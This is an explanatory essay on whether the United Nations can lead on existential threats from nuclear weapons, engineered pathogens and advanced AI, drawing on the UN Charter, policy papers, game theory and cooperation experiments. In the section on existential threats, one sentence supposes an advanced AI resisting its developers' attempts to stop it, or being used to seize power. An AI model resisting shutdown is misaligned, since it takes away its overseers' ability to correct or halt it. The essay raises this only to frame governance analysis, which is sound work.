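# Whether the United Nations can lead on existential technological threats, and what could replace it

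## The argument against UN leadership and the terms it uses

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945 by a treaty called the Charter, is an organisation of 193 states. Its first purpose is to keep the peace, and its members also use it to work on shared problems such as health, development and human rights. Because nearly every state belongs to it, many people look to it to govern technologies that could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity, above all nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others think that neither the UN nor any new body of the same reach could do this.

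Their argument has three premises:

1. Leading on such a threat takes trust and capacity, and the UN doesn't have enough of either.
2. A new global body would take too long to build.
3. The values and interests of the major blocs are too far apart for the UN or a new body to work.

If all of that is right, anyone who wants to govern these technologies needs an alternative to both the UN and a new global body built to replace it.

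The premises aren't independent. If the claim about the blocs were entirely true, it would be enough to rule out both options. It also explains part of the claim about capacity, since an organisation of states tends to be weak where its strongest members want it weak. Treating the UN's weakness and the division between great powers as separate objections therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

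In its strongest form, the claim about the blocs would also count against agreements outside the UN. If the United States and China can't agree on anything important inside the UN, it isn't obvious why they would agree in a smaller group. People who recommend a small-group agreement (a deal among a few states instead of all) need a weaker version of the claim, in which the powers are too divided to run a broad institution together but could still strike a narrow bargain over one danger that frightens them all.

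### What makes a threat existential

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's later definition, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Bostrom's, is a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term therefore covers human extinction and also permanent, drastic losses that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

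The threshold for an existential threat is very high. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century. He borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

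Existential risk is a problem for institutions even if one rejects Parfit's ranking. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that they won't wipe it out in the next hundred. It has no such record with its own inventions. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20%, though he added that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement.

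In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as arguably sources of existential risk. A large nuclear war would kill by blast, fire and radiation, and smoke from burning cities could then cool the climate and ruin harvests around the world. With synthetic biology, a state or a small group could build a pathogen more contagious and more lethal than any in nature. An advanced AI system could pursue aims its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it, or a few people could use one to seize power permanently.

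### What the UN can and cannot do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything, but it can only make recommendations to governments. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, sets the assessed contributions that members are legally obliged to pay, and can create subsidiary bodies. A member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its Assembly vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it couldn't pay. The Assembly could therefore set up a scientific panel on AI by resolution, as it did in August 2025, but it can't require any laboratory to allow inspections.

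The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII allows the Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists and then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications. If those are inadequate, it can turn to military action. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of states' domestic affairs, but it exempts Chapter VII enforcement from that rule.

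On paper this is a great deal of power. Nothing in the Charter's wording confines a "threat to the peace" to armies, so the Council could apply the phrase to a pathogen programme or an AI system and order every state to act. (It would have to borrow the muscle. The Charter's authors expected members to sign agreements placing forces at the Council's call, and no member ever has.)

Article 27 of the UN Charter limits the Security Council's ability to act. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, but all others need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single no from one of the five defeats a proposal that the other fourteen support. By long practice, an abstention doesn't count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but this duty doesn't apply to enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member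 can veto action against itself. The veto is especially awkward for the technologies at issue because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI.

The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by the Secretary-General. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, so the veto applies to this choice as well. The Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace, but he can't order a state to do anything.

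Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are more independent. Each has its own founding treaty, members and budget, and the UN coordinates them mainly by recommendation. The UN can also start negotiations to create new ones under Article 59, so "the UN" and "a new global body" aren't always rival options. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, is formally not a specialised agency, though it reports to the Assembly and the Council.

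Members can legally weaken the veto only with the consent of the five permanent Security Council members that hold it. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, and no veto applies to the call. But whatever the conference proposes needs the same ratifications as an Article 108 amendment.

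The Charter can still be amended. According to the UN's introductory note to the Charter, the General Assembly adopted amendments in December 1963 that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, and they came into force in August 1965. The most recent amendment, which concerned the Economic and Social Council, took effect in 1973. Amendment can be fairly quick when the five permanent members consent, but none of them has yet consented to give up its veto.

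### Who holds which premise

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the full argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that the UN generally can't override sovereign states on technology, that it lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up, and that spending cuts widen the gap. They also worry that its habit of deciding by consensus weakens a text to whatever the least willing member will sign. They note that critics had made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

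Their claim about timing is narrower than the premise that any new body would arrive too late. They think that open multilateral talks move too slowly to serve as an emergency response, and that governments in a crisis won't be able to negotiate from scratch. They expect that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, and they want governments to have draft treaties ready when it comes. They support this with case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. In their reading, crises led to lasting rules where institutions and trusted experts already existed and where the harm fell on all the major powers alike. COVID-19 had the scale and the urgency but still produced little. An obvious weakness of the plan is that, for existential risk, it works only if humanity survives the first serious AI crisis with its governments intact.

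The argument against UN leadership includes specific claims about each bloc's interests. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no reason to constrain them by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China can't accept verification (checks that each party is complying with an agreement) if it gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Middle powers, which have international influence but don't lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), want access to the technology more than they want strict rules. Readers can check these claims against what governments do. The claim that nations hold "increasingly divergent values" has less support. Its main example is the loosening alliance between the United States and Europe, which is little evidence of whether Washington and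 Beijing could agree on a shared danger.

Wilkinson and colleagues find the same shortage of technical capacity in national governments as in the UN, which weakens the case for most replacements, since a new club of states would inherit the problem. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, and by their account the major private laboratories spend more than that in a single week. Wilkinson and colleagues would still give the UN a role. They would use its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society, for informal talks ahead of a treaty, and they suggest that its digital technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.

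The UN's own Secretary-General, António Guterres, whose term runs until the end of December 2026, accepts the capacity premise. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) dates to 23 November, he said that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people. According to dpa-AFX, he thinks the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for this shift. He had made a similar point in January, when he told members that "1945 problem-solving will not solve 2026 problems", according to UN News (2026).

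But he rejects the conclusion. In a fuller account of the Bridgetown conversation, the Mexican newspaper Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, he insists that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. He wants to fix an ill-equipped UN by reforming it, starting with the Security Council, and he urged world leaders to do so in a September speech reported in Business Standard's *Security Council must reflect reality of today's world* (2026). But changing the Council's membership requires a Charter amendment, which needs the agreement of all five permanent members. Anyone who thinks the great powers are too divided to run the UN will doubt that they can agree to redesign it.

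Trust is a less clear term, because people who say the UN lacks it mean different things. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who became president of the General Assembly in September 2026, spoke of a "widening trust deficit" that members could close only by delivering results. Arab News' *As new session opens at UN, outgoing and incoming leaders warn* also reports the farewell of his predecessor, Annalena Baerbock, who told the Assembly that no country would be better off without the UN. That may be true even if the UN cannot lead on existential technological threats. President Trump has said that the UN has "great potential" but fails to fulfil it. The Express Tribune's *UN chief says global problems will not be solved by one power* reports his complaint that the UN had not backed peace initiatives led by the United States. The UN could answer Rahman's complaint by working better, but to answer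 Trump's it would have to side with Washington more often, and it would then probably lose trust in Beijing and Moscow.

### Five tasks

"Leading" is too vague to test. Governing a dangerous technology consists of five tasks, and an institution can be good at one and bad at another.

| Task | What it takes | What the UN can do under its present rules |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Find out what a technology can do and how dangerous it is, in a way that rivals accept | The Assembly can create expert panels, which depend on what governments and companies share |
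| Set rules | Decide what states and companies may not do | The Assembly recommends; the Council can bind all members; a treaty binds the states that join it |
| Verify compliance | Check that parties keep to the rules, including parties that would like to cheat | The Charter sets up no standing inspectorate for weapons or technology; a treaty or a Council decision can create one |
| Enforce | Make a breach cost more than it gains | The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes |
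| Act in an emergency | Decide and respond in hours or days | The Council must be able to meet at any time, and the Secretary-General can alert it; the veto still applies |

For AI, the difficulty starts with information, the first row of the table. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail. The UN has no direct authority over companies, and even a binding Security Council decision reaches them only through the governments that regulate them. For nuclear weapons, the facts are much better known, and the difficulty is enforcement, the fourth row, because the states with the largest arsenals can veto it.

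The same tests apply to any replacement. A small group of states with the best laboratories might establish facts and verify compliance better than the UN does, but have no accepted right to set rules for everyone else.

### Leader or forum

Much of the disagreement over the UN depends on which role people have in mind. A leader carries out the five tasks itself or directs those who do. A forum gives governments a place to meet, compare evidence and agree on common terms. The UN can also be a source of legitimacy, endorsing arrangements that others design and run. Legitimacy is the belief among governments or publics that an institution has the right to decide.

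The premise about capacity weakens the case for the UN as a leader much more than the case for it as a forum. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue look "mostly powerless" but could set agendas and produce influential, non-binding norms. The UN's recent meetings have kept to this more limited role. GDN Online reported that the organisers of the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, did not intend it to forge a treaty. The Bridgetown summit didn't seek binding rules either, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

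Defenders of the UN sometimes say "lead" when they mean running a forum. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, has a chapter titled "Why the UN Must Lead on Global AI Governance", but its other two main chapters are about the Dialogue's agenda and process, which are matters of running a forum well. Someone who fully accepts the case against UN leadership could still agree with most of such a programme.

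The difference is practical as well as verbal. If the UN is only a forum, some other body has to enforce rules and handle emergencies, because talk can't stop a pathogen or switch off an AI system. A forum can also do harm if governments point to it as a reason not to act elsewhere. But including more countries has value in itself. According to Guterres, as reported by Noroeste, 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Governments also have less reason to keep rules they didn't help write.

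Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) favours a middle position, which is to test solutions in smaller gatherings where national prestige matters less, then take the ones that earn trust to larger gatherings. This plan moves the hard early work out of the UN, but it still needs a forum where every other country can be asked to sign the result.

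## Models and laboratory games of shared danger

Hope for a narrow bargain between rivals depends on their fearing the same danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a reason to doubt that this fear is enough. States can all fear a catastrophe, understand it correctly and still cause it, because each considers only the harm to itself.

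### A race between five developers

Suppose five developers, companies or states, are building a dangerous kind of AI. Each can hold back, say by testing for longer or leaving the riskiest systems unbuilt, but loses 10 units by doing so. Each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. If all five hold back, there is no risk of catastrophe, and each developer that doesn't adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

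A developer that races alone saves 10 but raises the risk by 5 percentage points. It therefore loses 5 on average (5% of 100), for a net gain of 5. The other four also lose 5 each on average, but the developer doesn't take their losses into account.

| Developers racing | Risk of catastrophe | Expected cost to each racer | Expected cost to each restrained developer | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
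| 0 | 0% | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 15% | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| 5 | 25% | 25 | – | 125 |

A restrained developer that starts to race cuts its expected loss by 5 whatever the others do, from 10 to 5 if nobody else is racing and from 30 to 25 if everybody else is. So all five race, and each expects to lose 25 instead of the 10 it would expect to lose if all showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and it can arise even when no developer is reckless, mistaken or hostile.

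A treaty can change the result by punishing developers that race. Since a developer gains 5 by racing, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed 5. The penalty must therefore exceed 10 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, 50 if they catch one in ten, and 500 if they catch one in a hundred. Governments are unlikely to impose a penalty of 500, which is five times the cost of the catastrophe, so tougher punishments can't make up for bad verification.

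Could the developers police each other without a treaty? The economist Scott Barrett has worked on this problem for decades. In a prisoners' dilemma that the players face only once, Barrett (1999) concludes, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good. Repetition helps. If the five face the same choice every year, they can threaten to race for good once anyone else does. Cheating then gains 5 once and costs 15 in every later year, so a developer should comply if it values each year's losses at more than a quarter of the previous year's. (This assumes that a catastrophe doesn't end the game, which for existential risk is a lot to assume.)

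But the threat is weak because once one developer cheats, the other four lose 15 each if they stay restrained and 25 each if they carry it out. Together they do better by tolerating the cheat, and the cheat can work that out. Barrett makes the general point in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When two countries share a lake and one pollutes it, the other has good reason to pollute in return, so the threat is credible. With many countries, withdrawing cooperation hurts all those that still cooperate, so severe punishments stop being credible. Trade is easier to police because a country can raise tariffs on only the offender.

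The example also assumes that each developer would lose less than 200 in a catastrophe. If the loss were greater than that, adding 5 percentage points of risk would raise a developer's expected loss by more than the 10 it saved, and every developer would hold back out of self-interest. Surely extinction is worse for anyone than twenty times the loss from some delay, so selfishness alone does not explain a race towards extinction. Perhaps each developer thinks its own contribution to the risk is tiny. If it thought it was adding only a tenth of a percentage point, its loss in a catastrophe would have to exceed 10,000 for restraint to be in its interest. Or it may expect a large prize for winning, or fear a rival's victory nearly as much as the catastrophe. Evidence about the size of the risk could therefore change behaviour without any treaty, though only among developers that believe it.

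Risk does not have to rise in a straight line, either. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) showed in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that the shape of the risk curve can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. Suppose the first racer brings the full 25 points of risk and later ones add nothing. Nobody wants to go first, since that means losing 25 to save 10. Once somebody has, a player who holds back loses 10 and gains nothing, so everyone else races as well. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one good and one terrible, and the players most need assurance that the others will hold back.

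### How many states a danger requires

Safety from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Nobody can be shut out of it, and one country's safety doesn't use up another's, so every country is tempted to let others pay. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the outcome:

- A **single best effort** good needs only one country or group to succeed. If one state deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe.
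- A **weakest link** good depends on the country that does least. A disease isn't eradicated while it survives anywhere.
- An **aggregate effort** good depends on the sum of what everyone does, as with cutting greenhouse gases.

Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, places these on a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that require every country's participation. Either Monaco or Montenegro could prevent the eradication of polio, though both have little effect on the climate.

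All three technologies pose problems of every type. Barrett himself classifies inventing a vaccine as a single-best-effort problem and defending against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem. The other entries in the table apply his definitions.

| Technology | Single best effort | Weakest link | Aggregate effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Finding a way to make powerful systems safe, if the finder shares it | Stopping anyone from building a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself | Slowing a race in which each developer adds some risk |
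| Engineered pathogens | Inventing a vaccine | Preventing a release in any country | Cutting the total number of risky experiments |
| Nuclear weapons | Inventing better locks against unauthorised launch, if the inventor shares them | Guarding bomb material everywhere | Shrinking the arsenals whose smoke could ruin harvests |

Whether the UN is needed therefore depends on the type of problem, even within one technology. A single-best-effort problem may need no international body, only a state or company willing to pay for the solution and share it. For an aggregate-effort problem, an agreement can leave out many small contributors if it includes the large ones. The case for a universal body is strongest for weakest-link problems, because one missing state can undo everyone else's work.

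Barrett warns in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that treaties may be poorly suited to weakest-link goods, which need universal participation, because states are free not to join. World Health Organization regulations, by contrast, bind every member that doesn't explicitly opt out. Some countries also fall short because they are poor, and a penalty won't help a government that can't afford a secure laboratory. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of prevention, and none can count on the others to do their part.

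A country can be a weak link only if it can cause the harm. As long as very few states can build frontier AI, an agreement among those few could cover most of the danger, and the rest of the world could join later. As the technology gets cheaper, more states become essential (an agreement fails without them) and a small group loses its advantage. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if a catastrophe can't be avoided without large emitters such as China and the United States, each of them has a selfish reason to act once it is confident that enough others will.

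Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far, for instance to human rights and bans on cloning. The framework works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone easily qualifies, but slowing AI development doesn't, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees restraint only as a loss. States have to agree that restraint is beneficial before they can decide how to share the burden.

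### Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition

The five developers have no authority above them, and neither do states. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States can't watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are involved. People and governments also have a wide range of motives. Many act in their own interest, and a few are prepared to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

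Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate a civilisation that stayed in this condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade, so it includes disasters well short of existential ones. He thinks it's an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

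The race between developers belongs to a class he calls Type-2a, in which powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. He imagines that physicists in the Manhattan Project found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. Pathogens fit his Type-1 class better, in which a technology is so cheap and destructive that a handful of people could cause devastation with it. A pact between the United States and China wouldn't stop those people. Every country would have to police its own territory, and the others would need a way to deal with any that refused.

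Bostrom thinks that fully protecting a vulnerable world would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Global governance would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the development of the most dangerous technologies. It wouldn't have to make states cooperate on many other issues, and in theory a single dominant superpower could provide it. Bostrom also acknowledges the objection that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and that a permanent loss of that kind could itself be an existential catastrophe. He doesn't say which risk is greater.

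He is doubtful about waiting until a danger is obvious and then improvising. Governments need time to explain why they need an arrangement, negotiate it and set it up, and one stubborn state can delay it for decades. Protection could become necessary very soon after the danger becomes obvious, or even before it does. This counts against late cooperation by any group of states, although a few with a draft already agreed would lose less time than 193 starting from nothing.

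Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War, in which two superpowers that both accepted the reality of the nuclear threat failed for decades to remove it. That was a serious failure, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Bostrom credits international treaties and nonproliferation efforts with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. States with no authority above them can evidently reduce some dangers a good deal, even if they can't eliminate them.

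### Breadth, depth and unanimity

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in the 1990s that there is often a trade-off between a treaty's breadth, meaning how many states belong to it, and its depth, meaning how far it makes them depart from what they would have done without it. States may all obey a treaty because it requires little of them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argued that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits the others later can end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

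Suppose five states would accept cuts in some dangerous activity of at most 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and a treaty must require the same cut from every member. If all five join, the treaty can require at most 10 units from each, for a total of 50. If only the three states willing to cut the most join, it can require 30 from each, for a total of 90, so adding the other two makes the world less safe.

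Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict comes from requiring the same policy of every member. If each of the five states instead promises what it will accept, the full group removes 150 units, because the reluctant states no longer limit what the others promise.

Gilligan's reply is convincing for aggregate efforts, where one state's large cut can make up for another's small one. It is much less convincing for weakest-link problems. If a single unsafe laboratory can start a pandemic, a treaty that lets one member keep lower standards doesn't solve the problem. The same applies to a ban on training AI systems above some level of danger, though states could still take on different duties to report incidents or pay for inspections. Unequal commitments are also politically difficult, because a state that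 would accept a cut of 50 when everyone does the same may refuse when its rival promises 10.

Small and broad agreements can also follow one another. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, report that most experts don't see the two approaches as mutually exclusive, and that a deal between two countries can spur less motivated countries in global talks.

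Requiring everyone's consent also makes agreement less likely as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, two parties will both agree 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and five will all agree 59% of the time. For all 193 UN members, the chance is about 1.5 in a billion. Each member would have to be about 99.6% likely to agree for unanimity to have an even chance.

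This calculation illustrates the danger of vetoes, but it is a poor forecast of diplomacy because states don't decide independently. They copy allies, respond to the same evidence and wait to see what the great powers do. If every state's decision followed exactly the same considerations, the chance that all of them would agree would be 90%, however many there were. Negotiators also rewrite texts and offer money or exemptions to win over holdouts. But one important refusal can also lead to others. By Barrett's account, when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Australia also stayed out and Canada hesitated before joining.

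Most global decisions don't require unanimity. If each of 193 states independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a two-thirds majority is almost certain. A Charter amendment would have only about a 59% chance, because all five permanent members must ratify it, and a five-member club that required unanimity would have the same chance. On these assumptions, the UN's size is a much smaller obstacle than the number of states that can each block a decision.

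### Games with real money

Economists and biologists have tested some of these predictions in games played for money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

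A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain if the group reached its target. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 in the 90% version, €20 in the 50% version and €36 in the 10% version. Only players facing a 90% risk therefore had a clear selfish reason to want the group to succeed. Groups cooperated more when the risk was higher, but only five of ten reached the target at 90%, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

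Those players couldn't negotiate. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) let players negotiate and varied what they knew about the danger. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute.

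Eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe when the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. All ten did when the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and none of the twenty groups avoided catastrophe, whether or not the loss was also uncertain. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best of the other four only cut its probability to 80%. With the loss fixed and the threshold unknown, groups proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77.

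Uncertainty about the threshold turned the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma because it reduced the effect of a single chip on the risk. With a known threshold of 150 and everyone else giving 15, a student who holds back one chip saves at most €1 and loses €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so a student who gives a €1 chip gets back €0.20, while the group of ten gains €2.

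Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range of possible tipping points must be for a player to gain by buying an expensive chip. The chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return and lowers the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, so buying it pays only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They compared five versions of the game with 100 students each.

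| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape the catastrophe still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the 140 to 160 version, every group suffered the catastrophe. The results for the narrowest and widest versions match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same sessions, so the two papers together are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

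This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows which capability or amount of computing power would make a system uncontrollable, or how bad crossing that threshold would be. A scientific body such as the UN's Scientific Panel could narrow the range and still change too little. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. The formula also implies that the dividing line moves out as the loss grows, though these experiments didn't test this. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, it would reach 100 chips, enough in theory to make cooperation stable even in the widest version. As in the race, much depends on what states believe. If they believed that extinction was at stake, they could cooperate under far more uncertainty than the students did.

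Sanctions are another way to change the incentives. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor lost 0.6. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. When members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions were far higher and didn't decline.

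In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, Irwin draws on research of this kind to recommend letting cooperators punish defectors without having to stop cooperating themselves. The five AI developers could not do this, because their only punishment was to race. Governments have other options, such as restricting trade or cutting off the supply of advanced chips. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that trade restrictions can make joining a treaty the selfish choice, as long as an outsider loses more from them than it gains by staying out and each state expects the others to join.

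Punishment can also be misdirected. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), and some players punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had. In the cities where this was common, the power to punish did much less to increase cooperation. Sanctions probably need some agreement on who has broken the rules, which is hard to get between blocs that distrust each other's inspectors.

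### From students to states

The students risked losing €15, whereas a government deciding whether to halt an AI programme has to answer to voters, generals and companies, and may lose a war if it guesses wrong. States also differ enormously in power, while the students in Magdeburg all had the same accounts and chips. None of the success rates can therefore be read as the odds of a treaty, and the figure of eight groups in ten applies only to those groups under those rules.

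Experiments can isolate causes because a laboratory can repeat a negotiation and change only the uncertainty, which is impossible with real negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell their players that the game was about climate, so opinions about climate policy can't explain the collapse. They accept that real negotiations are more complex than their game. The EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* quotes them as saying that "the basic incentive problem, however, is the same".

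States can inspect each other's accounts before deciding, pay a reluctant player to join or refuse to trade with a cheat. The students could do none of these, so their failure in such a simple setting doesn't mean that states must do worse. In other ways the students had it easier. An extinction would leave no second chance, while groups that failed Milinski's game could learn by playing it again, as Anna Dreber, then a researcher at Harvard, told IPS.

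Later experiments resemble diplomacy somewhat more closely. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players each. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the original 90% game and added a version in which players' starting funds ranged from €20 to €60. Hard bargaining and an unfair division of the burden emerged quickly in these experiments. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* is more encouraging about the blocs. Letting players share how they felt and what they expected improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it did not sway the committed free riders.

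The strongest reply to this pessimism comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, including Swiss villagers who had looked after their alpine meadows for centuries. Many of these groups preserved the resource without a government or private owner in charge, although simple models predicted they would ruin it. They made rules that fitted local conditions, monitored each other, and punished offenders lightly at first and more heavily if they persisted. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found much the same in the laboratory. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), players who could talk and choose their own system of penalties came close to the best possible result without outside enforcement.

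Cooperation is possible without a world government, a point missing from much of the case against the UN. The parties may not need a single body at the top to govern a danger if they can monitor each other and answer small breaches with small penalties. Frontier AI shares some features with Ostrom's successful groups, since the main developers are few and deal with each other repeatedly.

But the villagers Ostrom studied could see their neighbours' cows. They could also survive a bad year and adjust the rules before the next one, usually under a national government that let them organise and kept the peace. A secret AI training run is far harder to spot, and graduated penalties are useless if the first serious offence kills the people who would impose them. Ostrom's approach therefore suits the conduct that comes before a catastrophe, such as skipping safety tests or not reporting incidents,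 much better than the act that causes it.

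## Surveys of trust in the United Nations

Sanctions work badly when rivals can't agree on who broke the rules. A trusted outsider could settle the question, but the UN can do this only if both the public and governments trust it. People trust the UN when they think well of it or believe that it does its job. Governments show the kind of trust that matters most for dangerous technologies when they give the UN secrets, admit its inspectors or accept its authority over decisions they may dislike.

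Surveys measure the public's trust in the UN and reveal very little about whether governments trust it. A government that opens an AI laboratory to inspectors might lose a military lead, while a person answering a poll risks nothing. Governments also don't simply follow public opinion. In *United Nations Seen as Necessary but Ineffective*, a 2025 Gallup poll, 60% of Americans wanted to keep or increase their country's funding of the UN, although President Trump was calling for cuts. Public confidence has some influence because elected leaders need voters to accept a treaty's burdens, but it can't replace a government's own willingness to cooperate.

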